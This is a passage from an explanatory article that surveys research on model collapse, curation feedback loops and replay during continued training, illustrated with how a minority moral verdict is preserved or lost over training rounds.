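- Four concern the range of outputs. Variety may shrink to nothing, distinct clusters of real data may vanish or blur together, rare data may disappear, or the model may invent data unlike anything in the original.

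If any rise in error counts as collapse, the face generators collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues think that Alemohammad and colleagues implicitly used this definition. If error must rise without limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues require, models whose error plateaus have not collapsed. The formal definition in the original paper differs slightly from both and requires the distance from real data to keep growing from one generation to the next. A loop that has levelled off no longer meets that definition, even though its models remain worse than the first.

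Schaeffer also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this isn't a neutral account. But *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper led by Alemohammad, draws much the same distinction. It calls a loop "mitigated" if its error levels off at a worse value than the first model's, and it puts the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues in that category. It reserves "prevented" for loops that avoid the loss, for instance by taking in fresh real data. Both sides could therefore agree that error rises and then levels off. However, the plot for faces covers only about six generations, a short run for inferring a permanent plateau.

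For moral views, the level at which error plateaus matters more than whether we call the result collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider most fears about collapse overstated, but they take the loss of rare data seriously because average error can hide it.

They also show that in the bell-curve example of Shumailov and colleagues, error grows without limit because the centre of the curve drifts from its original position, while the shrinking spread adds only a limited amount. A developer who tracked only the average error of a model's moral ratings could therefore mistake a shift in the typical rating for a loss of variety, or miss a loss of variety altogether.

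### A share that guarantees stability

A fixed set of real data can be enough, according to Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*. They prove that a loop is stable if the starting model is good enough and real data make up enough of each round. Let s be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. Their condition is

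s × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. α reflects how sharply the fit worsens as a model moves away from the best one, and L limits how much this sharpness varies between data points. The condition therefore allows more synthetic data when the best model matches the real data more closely. Even with a perfect match (ε = 0), each round needs more than two real examples for every synthetic one, which means over two thirds of its data must be real.

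When the condition holds, a model that starts close to the best version moves back towards it. If the match is perfect, each round divides the remaining distance by at least (1 − s)/s. With 80 percent real data, s is 1/4, so each round cuts the distance to at most a third of its previous value.

Bertrand and colleagues note that this result requires no fresh data, which conflicts with the conclusion of Alemohammad and colleagues. However, the theorem assumes unlimited samples, which rules out the random loss that can remove a minority view. With limited samples, they prove only that the model probably stays near its best version, so it could still level off somewhat worse than the first model. The experiments also differed. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Alemohammad and colleagues trained every generation from scratch, while Bertrand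 and colleagues kept fine-tuning the same model.

The two-thirds share of real data is enough for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. Their experiments suggest it sometimes isn't. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, one type of generator remained stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On faces, the same type was stable with more than two real images for each synthetic one, but its error could keep rising when the amounts were equal. In these generators, variety increased over the rounds while the quality of individual images declined.

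### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they conclude that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. Their main example is again linear regression, but here the real outputs follow weights w and the synthetic outputs follow different weights, w + δ.

Let p be the synthetic share of the data. With a very large dataset, the fitted weights approach a blend of the two rules:

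(1 − p) × w + p × (w + δ) = w + pδ

The model is therefore wrong by p times the difference between the rules, and its squared error contains p². When there are many more examples (n) than inputs (d), the result is

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and c² is the average squared gap between real and synthetic outputs. More data shrink the noise term but leave p²c² unchanged.

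"Collapse" here means losing the benefit of more data, and that loss can be small. At a synthetic share of 1 percent, p² is 0.0001, so the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what training only on synthetic data would leave. If σ² and c² are equal, this remaining error exceeds the noise only with more than 10,000 examples per input. At a synthetic share of 99 percent, 98 percent of the full squared gap remains.

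Suppose 20 percent of people excuse the son, but a model writing synthetic verdicts excuses him only 5 percent of the time. The next model would learn to excuse him 19.85 percent of the time if 1 percent of its training verdicts were synthetic, and 5.15 percent of the time if 99 percent were. Collecting more human and synthetic verdicts in the same proportions would only make those figures more precise.

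The result assumes that the gap between real and synthetic data stays the same size as the dataset grows, and that the synthetic share doesn't shrink to zero. The π²/6 bound for accumulation instead assumes that each model's new errors are random and average zero, so the two results don't contradict each other. A systematic bias in how a model writes moral verdicts would be closer to the fixed gap that Dohmatob and colleagues study.

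Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues support the theory more strongly for images than for language. When they trained small networks on handwritten digits, mixing in synthetic data made the gains from more data slow and eventually stop. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on BabiStories, a model-written imitation of TinyStories, with varying amounts of synthetic text. Synthetic text slowed the improvement, but they did not observe a plateau. They expect a plateau or very slow gains at larger scales.

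They then consider repeated rounds that mix real data with the latest model's outputs, as replay does. In this case the gap can shrink, because it depends on how accurate the latest model is. The error eventually settles at

1 / (1 − p²)

times the error of a model with the same amount of entirely real data. This multiple is 1.3 for a replay share of 50 percent, 5.3 for 10 percent and about 50 for 1 percent. So any fixed replay share keeps the error bounded in this model, but a small share allows a large error.

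The formula assumes that errors in successive rounds are independent. This assumption fits newly collected data better than stored examples that a developer reuses. In an experiment with half real and half synthetic data, repeated mixing did worse than training on the real half alone. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that repeated mixing mostly neutralises the synthetic data and relies on the real data.

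### How much human data protects rare views

The bounds so far concern a model's overall error or its distance from the best version. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) work with the probabilities of different outputs, which makes it easier to follow a single minority view. They assume that each round adds both model outputs and fresh human data to the pool, and ask what ratio of human to synthetic examples, μ, guarantees stability.

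An earlier bound by two of the same researchers used the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, which can be misleading when there are many possible outputs. Suppose there are 10,000 moral arguments, and two models each use a different half of them equally often. The models share no arguments, but the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02, on a scale that goes up to about 1.4. The Fisher-Rao distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, is at its maximum.

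With this stricter measure, the human data required grows much faster with the number of possible outputs. If the error is to shrink in proportion to that number, the earlier analysis suggested that ten times as many outputs would need ten times as much human data per synthetic example, while the new analysis suggests more than 300 times as much.

The full threshold depends on the temperature, the training error and the share of the rarest output, δ. If the temperature is 1 and there is no training error, it simplifies to

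μ > 2/δ²

In the son's case, the rarer verdict has a share of 20 percent, so the guarantee requires more than 50 human verdicts for every synthetic one. For a view held by 1 percent of people, it requires more than 20,000, and a developer with that much human data would have little need for synthetic data.

These figures are far higher than necessary in this simple case. In the same equations, with a temperature of 1 and no training error, any positive amount of fresh human data eventually brings the model back to the human split. The bound is a cautious theoretical guarantee, and Marchi and colleagues report no experiments.

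One step in their proof is more useful in practice. If training error is negligible, a view's long-run share is at least its original share multiplied by the human share of each round's new data. With 10 percent human data, for example, a view that 20 percent of people hold keeps a share of at least 2 percent. This minimum disappears if training error is too large relative to the human examples of a view, which happens first for rare views.

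The table below applies their equations to the son, with model outputs sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which moderately favours the more common verdict. The figures are illustrative and leave out training error and random sampling.

| Human share of each round's new data | Guaranteed minimum for "permissible" | Long-run share of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 15.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 3.3% |
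| 1% | 0.2% | 0.26% |

Replaying human data at the same shares would give the same long-run figures, because the balance between human data and model outputs is the same. With 1 percent human data, the minority verdict doesn't vanish, but it keeps only about an eightieth of its original share.

### A small moral corpus in a large synthetic one

Suppose a developer has 30,000 human moral examples, slightly fewer than the number of anecdotes in *Scruples*, and 2.97 million synthetic ones. Human data make up 1 percent of the pool, so there are 99 synthetic examples for each human one. That ratio is almost 200 times what the stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues allows even in the best case. Their theorem therefore doesn't guarantee stability here, though it doesn't predict collapse either.

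The 30,000 human examples are a small share of the pool, but a view that appears in 1 percent of them would still have about 300 examples. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to remove the view if the developer trains on the whole pool. If the developer instead trained on 100,000 examples picked at random, only about 1,000 would be human, and about ten of those would express the view. If the synthetic part of the pool then grew tenfold, the expected number would fall to one. The developer could avoid this by reserving a fixed share of the 100,000 for human data. The findings of Kazdan and colleagues are also a reason to test whether the model does better with less synthetic text, since 30,000 human examples may be enough for it to learn from directly.

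The outcome over many rounds depends mostly on whether the errors in the synthetic data are random or consistent. If they are random, keeping the whole pool should lead to a plateau, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue, although nobody has measured how high that plateau is for rare moral views. If the synthetic verdicts are consistently too stern, the result of Dohmatob and colleagues implies that the model will learn most of that sternness, and enlarging both parts of the pool equally won't help. Fresh human judgments each round would help, as Alemohammad and colleagues describe, but if the model's sampling favoured common answers, a 1 percent supply would still leave the minority verdict close to the bottom row of the table.

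The relevant ratio of human to synthetic data is probably the one among texts on similar questions. Synthetic computer code contains little about whether a son may deceive his father, so human moral writing could be a tiny part of all the training data and still supply most of what a model learns about such cases. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested mixtures by topic. If it is right, a developer with few human moral examples could raise their share of the moral data by generating less synthetic moral text, without collecting more human data or cutting synthetic data on other subjects.

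## When a judge selects which outputs are kept

Most of the results so far assume that a model's outputs enter the next round unselected. Developers who use models to improve models usually generate several outputs and keep the ones a judge prefers. The judge might be a user choosing between images, a paid rater, a reward model, or a language model applying written principles, as with the harm labels in Constitutional AI. Researchers call this curation. It creates a systematic tilt by design, because the judge favors the same kinds of outputs every round.

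Developers often want the judge's selections to eliminate certain outputs. If the judge rejects advice to blackmail people, the model should stop giving such advice. But the judge also responds to differences the developer never considered, and repeated training on its selections can turn a slight preference into the only kind of answer the model gives.

### Keeping one output out of several

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of selection mathematically. It starts from how people use image generators such as Midjourney. A user types a prompt, receives four images and asks for a larger version of one. The dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged.

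In each round of the mathematical model, the current generator draws K outputs at random and a judge picks one. The next generator trains on the winners. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the judge likes it, and the judge picks output x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

So the judge usually picks the output with the highest reward, but not always.

Suppose a model writes two verdicts on the son who hid his father's diagnosis. If the verdicts agree, the judge's choice makes no difference. If they differ, suppose the judge picks "wrong" three times out of four. When q is the current share of "permissible", the next share is

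q_new = q² + 2q(1 − q) × 1/4

The minority share falls from 20 percent to 12, then 6.7, then 3.6 over three rounds. Expected disagreement would take about 69 rounds to halve if 100 verdicts were sampled at random each round, but this judge removes most of it in three. Even a judge who picks the stern verdict only 55 times out of 100 eventually cuts the minority share by about a tenth each round.

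In general, Ferbach and colleagues write one round as

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the factor by which selection multiplies an output's share. It depends on the reward of x and on the competition from the model's other outputs. H always lies between 0 and K, so with four candidates a view's share can at most quadruple in one round. Offering fewer candidates therefore restrains the judge. For a rare verdict that loses three comparisons out of four, H is about 0.5 with two candidates and 0.4 with four, and it approaches a third with very many.

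When a judge selects the outputs, even a common view can be lost if the judge tends to reject it, whereas random sampling mostly endangers rare views. If the judge in this example preferred "permissible" three times out of four, the other verdict, which 80 percent of people gave, would disappear.

### Why differences in reward vanish

Without real data, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least

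(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward available at the start. The average can never exceed e^r*, which limits the total of all the rises. If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would keep climbing by at least a fixed amount and would eventually pass its maximum. The variance must therefore shrink to zero. The loop can come to rest only when every remaining output has the same reward.

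The proof also shows that if the first model produces some outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges on those outputs, in their original proportions. Differences that don't affect the reward therefore survive, apart from random loss. A judge who cared only about spelling would leave the split over the son at 80 to 20, as long as people on both sides spelled equally well.

That condition is easy to violate by accident. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own selected images for ten rounds, starting from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce only aeroplanes. They then rewarded images for how confidently a classifier recognised them. This reward favoured no class explicitly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions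 became steadily more uneven.

A moral judge that prefers "well-reasoned" answers could have the same effect. If it was trained on more polished arguments for one side of a dispute, it may score that side higher without being told to. No experiment in this work tested moral text, but the mechanism requires only that the quality a judge rewards correlate with the position an answer takes.

Selection is also closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with very many candidates, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as this kind of training with a penalty of strength 1/t. After ten rounds, the penalty is effectively a tenth as strong as after one, even if developers change no settings.

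### A panel of judges who disagree

A natural remedy is to use many judges with different views. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the model to raters whose preferences differ. They prove that the loop converges whether it trains only on synthetic data or mixes in reference data, provided that raters choose from an unlimited number of candidates. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the raters' disagreement survives.

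Suppose 20 percent of raters choose "permissible" whenever they can, and the other 80 percent choose "wrong" whenever they can. The panel matches the public exactly. A supporter of the son can pick "permissible" only if at least one candidate says so, and an opponent picks it only if every candidate does. The new share is therefore

q_new = 0.2 × (1 − (1 − q)^K) + 0.8 × q^K

With two candidates, the minority view's share of outputs falls from 20 percent to 10.4, 4.8 and then 2.1 percent over three rounds. With ten candidates, it settles at about 17 percent. When a view is rare, each round multiplies its share by roughly the number of candidates times the proportion of raters who favour it. A view favoured by a fifth of raters therefore persists only if raters choose from more than five candidates.

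This illustrative calculation assumes that raters are unrealistically firm and that developers train directly on the winning outputs. It still gives a reason to examine the format of a comparison as well as who makes it. Preference labels commonly compare two answers, and in this example that format lets the majority win completely, even with a representative panel.

Real panels are often unrepresentative too. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, an image dataset, that its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

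### What mixing in human data guarantees

Bertrand and colleagues' stability theorem, which involves no judge, covers only training loops with more than two thirds real data. Ferbach and colleagues extend it to any positive share of real data, if the best available model fits those data closely enough.

A judge moves even a perfect model away from the real distribution. If the model starts with the human split on the son, the shift begins immediately. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r then stays above its level in the reference data, so the judge keeps some influence however long the loop runs.

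They also limit how far the model can move. Let λ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

distance from the reference data ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The condition on λ means that real data must make up more than 1 − 1/K of each round, which is over half with two candidates and over three quarters with four.

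Even where it applies, this bound may not protect a minority view. With two candidates and 80 percent real data, it allows a distance of up to 0.288 from the human split. A model that always condemned the son would be only 0.223 away, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

A more useful guarantee follows directly from the update rule. If η is the synthetic share of each round's data, then 1 − η is the replay share, and

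p(t+1)(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(t)(x) × H(x)

The first term is the contribution of the reference data. The second is the contribution of selected outputs, and it can't be negative, because it multiplies a synthetic share, a probability and a positive factor. Dropping it gives

p(t+1)(x) ≥ (1 − η) × p_ref(x)

Every view therefore makes up at least its share of the human data multiplied by the replay share, the same minimum as in Marchi and colleagues' proof for loops without a judge. With a 10 percent replay share, "permissible" still makes up at least 2 percent of the training mixture, no matter how many candidates and rounds there are or how strongly the judge selects against it.

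The model's own outputs meet this minimum only if the model reproduces its training data exactly, which real models don't, and the developer exempts the human data from the judge's selection. The guarantee also covers everything in the reference data, including views nobody may want to keep. If 4 percent of the human moral text defends cruelty to outsiders, a 50 percent replay share keeps that view at 2 percent or more.

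Developers can also use human data to filter outputs, discarding those that don't resemble the human examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that this can speed up the loss of variety. It considers organisations that each hold only part of the real data. A filter based on a partial sample can't distinguish valid but uncommon outputs from poor ones, so it discards both. The problem is worst when real data are scarce, so a small collection of human moral judgments is probably safer as training material than as a filter for synthetic judgments.

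### The hundred judges under a constant tilt

The following calculation illustrates how much accumulation helps if the tilt never stops. Its figures are hypothetical and don't come from a study. Suppose each model writes "permissible" half as often as it appears in its training data, so 20 percent in the data becomes 10 percent in the model's outputs. All batches are the same size, and the calculation ignores random sampling.

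Under replacement, the share s simply halves:

s_(k+1) = s_k / 2

After one human batch and nine model-written batches, the newest batch contains 20 / 2⁹, or 0.04 percent.

Under accumulation, the pool after k batches has a share a_k, and the next batch has half of that. The new average is

a_(k+1) = (k × a_k + a_k / 2) / (k + 1) = a_k × (1 − 1/(2(k + 1)))

The share is 7.0 percent after ten batches and 2.3 percent after 100. It roughly halves each time the number of batches quadruples, and it keeps falling toward zero.

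Accumulation protected the same view from random loss because the expected loss in round k shrank with 1/k², which adds up to a small total. The loss from a judge's tilt shrinks only with 1/k, and its total keeps growing because every new batch is wrong in the same direction.

Replay with a 10 percent human share gives

r_(k+1) = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × r_k / 2

The share stops changing when r_(k+1) equals r_k, which happens at 2% / 0.55, or 3.6 percent. With a 50 percent human share, it happens at 10% / 0.75, or 13.3 percent. The table also includes a milder tilt, in which each model writes the verdict at 90 percent of its training share.

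| Share of "permissible" in the training data | Half, 10 batches | Half, 100 batches | 90 percent, 10 batches | 90 percent, 100 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.04% | almost 0% | 7.7% | under 0.001% |
| Accumulation | 7.0% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Replay, 10% human | 3.6% | 3.6% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| Replay, 50% human | 13.3% | 13.3% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

At ten batches, accumulation and 10 percent replay both have 10 percent human data, but accumulation preserves about twice as much of the minority view under the stronger tilt. This is because its synthetic data include early batches that have lost less of the view, while replay uses only the latest batch. Accumulation falls behind replay at the 39th batch under the stronger tilt and after about 900 batches under the milder one, which is more than any developer is likely to run. When the tilt is weak and the rounds are few,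 keeping all the data may therefore preserve more of the minority view than replaying a small fixed share of human data.

The same arithmetic applies if the model writes faithfully and a judge then halves the view's share. The judge who chose "wrong" three times out of four did roughly this once the view was rare. But if the tilt is in the model's writing, users see the view less often than the table suggests. With 10 percent replay and the stronger tilt, they would see "permissible" only 1.8 percent of the time.

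Published work on this combination is less direct. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a system that records a model's interactions as history and later collects them as training data. It found that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Models that behaved this way were more stable in image classification, labelling the roles of people and objects in pictures, and language generation. This agrees with the contrast in the calculation, since a model that gives each verdict as often as it appears in the training data adds no bias that could accumulate.

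Sampling at a low temperature also favors some outputs over others. In the story experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulating data kept average loss stable even at a low temperature. But average loss would barely change if a rare view became rarer.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models over several rounds on maths solutions filtered by a reward model. It reports that performance first improved and then deteriorated when the amount of synthetic data stayed constant from round to round. Increasing the amount each round gave smoother and generally rising results, though some runs still declined after very extensive fine-tuning. Because performance improved at first, a developer who tested only the first few rounds could miss the later decline. Developers can check maths answers, so a reward model is probably more likely to be right about them than about a moral dispute.

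### When the judges' preferences change as well

The models discussed so far treat the judge's preferences as fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences change in response to the model's outputs. They cite earlier experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. In their setup, the reward depends on how well an output's features match users' current preferences. After each round, those preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the newly trained model's average output.

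Without reference data, the loop can end with a model that produces only one kind of output and users who want only that kind. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", and any option can become the winner if it starts with a large enough advantage. A developer who then surveyed users would find them content, because their preferences would have narrowed along with the model's outputs.

With enough reference data, there is one stable outcome, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. The condition they prove is

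η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where

L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

Here τ measures how sharply users choose. If one output matches their preferences perfectly and another doesn't match at all, they favour the first by odds of e^τ to 1. Putting numbers into the formula gives very strict limits:

| τ | Odds in favour of the matching output | Largest synthetic share the condition allows |
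|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.28% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.0000000094% |

Wei and colleagues used τ = 5 in their main experiments. At that value, the guarantee allows fewer than one synthetic example in ten billion. Yet when they used 10 percent synthetic data, about a billion times the limit, the proportions of the image classes stayed nearly equal for all 20 rounds.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its constants describe the worst case. It overstates the required share of reference data most clearly at τ = 0, where users choose at random. Any positive share would then bring a perfect learner back to the reference distribution, but the condition requires more than 83 percent. Developers can't use this formula to set a realistic replay share.

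In the main experiments, an image generator first trained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 candidates each round, and simulated users selected 5,000 of them. With no reference data and an initial preference for aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. With an initial preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. With half synthetic and half reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50 percent.

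These results fit the theory well. With fixed preferences and very many candidates, the paper's equilibrium formula gives about 55 percent aeroplanes and just over 5 percent for each other class. The guaranteed minimum is exactly 5 percent, half of each class's 10 percent share. In the experiment, the four other classes Wei and colleagues tabulate ended between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. A judge that is selective enough can therefore push disfavoured views almost down to the minimum, which for the son's defenders would be 2 percent under 10 percent replay.

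The experiments provide less evidence about changing preferences. With β = 0.01, about 82 percent of the users' original preferences remained after 20 rounds. The two runs with 10 percent synthetic data ended with similar images mostly because both received the same reference data; the simulated users' preferences still differed. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3 without reference data, one class still came to dominate, though more slowly.

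### A language model that fell below the minimum

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Without reference data, selecting for sports raised that category's share above 90 percent in ten rounds. Reference data again prevented it from dominating so completely.

But world news fell below the guaranteed minimum. It made up 12 percent of the outputs, when 90 percent reference data, spread equally over the categories, should have kept it at 22.5 percent or more. GPT-2 hadn't learned the proportions in its training data. It wrote the categories in unequal proportions even when it trained only on reference data, so the judge wasn't the main cause of the shortfall.

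This is the most important evidence against relying on the formula for moral text. The minimum applies to the training data, and a language model can still express a view much less often than it appears in those data. GPT-2 is small and old, and it was fine-tuned on only 2,500 articles each round, so larger models may do better. Even so, a developer would need to measure how often a model expresses minority views, because this can't be inferred from the training data alone.

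Developers can compensate by giving vulnerable categories extra weight in the reference data. Wei and colleagues propose a way to find the mixture that needs the least reference data to keep selected categories above a target. For the images, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8 percent. Their mixture gave each of these about 24 percent of the reference data and left out aeroplanes, birds, cats, deer and dogs. All four classes met the target with 33 percent reference data, whereas a mixture with equal proportions of every class missed it even with 50 percent.

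The researchers wanted world news to make up 15 percent of GPT-2's outputs, but had to set the target in their calculation at 40 percent to allow for the model's imperfect learning. The cost figures imply that world news then made up about 44 percent of the reference articles, yet it reached only 14 percent of the outputs.

The same idea could offset a known tilt in the case of the son. If each model halves the share of the minority verdict, "permissible," and human data make up half of each round, the replayed human verdicts would need to be 30 percent "permissible" instead of 20 to hold the training mixture at 20 percent. With only 10 percent human data, the mixture would reach only about 18 percent even if every replayed human verdict were "permissible."

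Once the stored data are reweighted to steer the model, they no longer reflect how often people gave each verdict. Someone must decide which views to protect, and a view left out of the reference data has no guaranteed minimum. Wei and colleagues note that the method does not favor any particular attribute and that someone could also use it to filter out particular content.

### Unreliable judges and connected models

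Some judges may be careless or hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add malicious users whose rewards differ from those of genuine users. The model still moves towards what genuine users want if the outputs that malicious users like also tend to appeal to genuine users, but this is no longer guaranteed if the two sets of rewards tend to oppose each other.

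In experiments on CIFAR-10, researchers altered 20 percent of the comparisons. When they chose which comparisons to alter so as to do the most damage, the model came to produce mainly the classes that users liked least. Random alterations were much less harmful, although the results varied between runs. A small but coordinated group could therefore affect a model's moral views more than the same amount of careless labelling.

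Adding real images moved the model towards the real distribution of classes but not towards what users preferred. Wei and Zhang conclude that limited real data don't defend against this manipulation. That is right if the aim is to satisfy users, but a developer who wants to keep the range of views in the human record would want the model to return to the real distribution. Human data can preserve that range without satisfying users, because they contain no information about which outputs users would now choose.

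Wei and Zhang warn that a developer who removes suspicious judgments by detecting outliers can also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. A rater who regularly excuses deception may be malicious or may belong to the 20 percent minority.

Even good selection can have unexpected effects when models learn from one another. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on mixtures of real data, their own outputs and each other's. They prove that if the share of real data in each round is above a certain threshold, both models settle at a single stable point. Above that threshold, using synthetic data changes the models' alignment with their users' preferences, compared with training only on real data, by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share.

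Yet increasing the amount of human-selected data for one model can lower its own alignment or the other's. Suppose a text model writes captions for an image model, which produces material for the text model. A change that directly improves the captions can also alter the images, which can then make the captions worse. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example in which this feedback reverses the benefit. With their numbers, however, the two models would move further and further from the stable point if the loop ran, so the example shows only that the effect can change sign.

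Their simulation is more convincing. Each model consisted of 24 numbers, and the researchers varied how strongly two models influenced each other. When the influence was weak, more human selection for the first model improved the alignment of both. When it was strong, the first model's alignment still improved, but the second's got worse.

Developers already train on text from the web, which includes other companies' outputs. Models trained in separate loops could still disagree with one another about moral questions, but if companies train on each other's selected outputs, one company's judge can influence all of their models. A developer with a balanced panel of raters and a large store of human verdicts could then still pick up a bias from data that another company's judge selected.

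## Replaying human text and judgments while one model keeps training

Most of the loops described so far train each new model from scratch or from the same starting point. Developers often keep training the model they already have, because starting again costs far more. The model's earlier behaviour then carries over in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but human views it learned early are often still at risk. Training on new material can destroy abilities that have little to do with that material, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

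Xie and Hu distinguish forgetting from model collapse. Forgetting happens because new learning interferes with old, whoever wrote the new material, whereas collapse comes from training on model outputs. A model that keeps training on its own moral advice could have both problems, but most measurements of replay concern only forgetting.

### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

At each step of training a neural network, the training program computes the loss (how badly the model predicts a batch of examples) and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, write the average step as a sum over all examples, old and new, each weighted by its chance of entering the current batch. Once training moves on to new examples, that chance is zero for every old one. If a step then improves the answers to new examples but damages the answers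 to old ones, no term in the sum counteracts the damage.

The damage occurs because the same weights contribute to many answers. If a model trains for a long time on stern verdicts about lying in business, the weights that link lying to condemnation grow stronger, and they also affect the verdict on the son who hid his father's diagnosis.

According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (2023), Robins introduced rehearsal, another name for replay, to neural networks in the 1990s. In the version Verwimp and colleagues study, the program keeps a small store of old examples, called a buffer. At each step it adds some of them to the new batch, updates the weights on both together, and then decides which new examples to store. In their experiments, a batch contained ten new examples and ten stored ones.

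A developer who wants to preserve human moral data would have to reserve space for it in the replay buffer. A common rule gives every example seen so far an equal chance of staying in the buffer, so the human share would shrink as model outputs arrive, just as it does under accumulation.

*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes revisiting each old task in turn after the model has learned the new one, as an alternative to mixing old and new examples in each batch.

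### The combined loss

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the loss under replay as

L_mix = (1 − p) × L_new + p × L_old

where L_new is the average loss on the new data, L_old is the average loss on the stored data, and p is the replay share. In a moral training loop, L_new would come from synthetic advice and L_old from human material.

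Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use a slightly different form:

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

Dividing the first formula by 1 − p turns it into the second, with λ = p / (1 − p). A replay share of 10 percent corresponds to a λ of 0.11. Marek and colleagues set λ to 10 in some of their experiments, which gives old data the same weight as a replay share of 91 percent.

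### Replay shares in practice

An early use of replay in a commercial chatbot's training was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They responded by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The training maximised

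average of [reward − β × log(π / π₀)] + γ × average of log π(original text)

Here π is the probability the current model gives a text, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning. The β term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were. The γ term is the replay, which rewards the model for predicting the original text well. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pieces of original text for each answer the model wrote, and set γ to 27.8. They had also mixed 10 percent original text into the preceding stage of fine-tuning.

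Replay reduced the drops in score on all the tests and reversed some of them, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. It hardly changed how much human raters liked the model's answers. Raising the penalty coefficient β instead lowered reward a lot and never fully restored the two reading scores that the researchers used to compare the methods. The penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas replay trained the model directly on the older kind of text.

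Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured the effect of different replay shares more systematically. They took a model with 405 million parameters that had learned from 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mostly German. For every English token they replayed, they removed a German one, so all runs needed the same computing power. The loss on English text was 2.17 before the German training. Afterwards it was higher in every run:

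| Replay share | Loss on English text | Loss on German text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

A replay share of 1 percent prevented about half of the forgetting and barely hurt performance on German. A share of 10 percent prevented about four fifths of the forgetting. When the new data were also English, forgetting was much milder, and 5 percent replay limited the rise in loss to 0.06. A model with about 10 billion parameters gave similar results in that English test.

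Bethune and colleagues report that as little as 1 percent is enough. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs. Their new datasets had at most 30 million tokens, so there was far less new material to cause forgetting than in the German experiment. They fit the rise in loss on the old data with

A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

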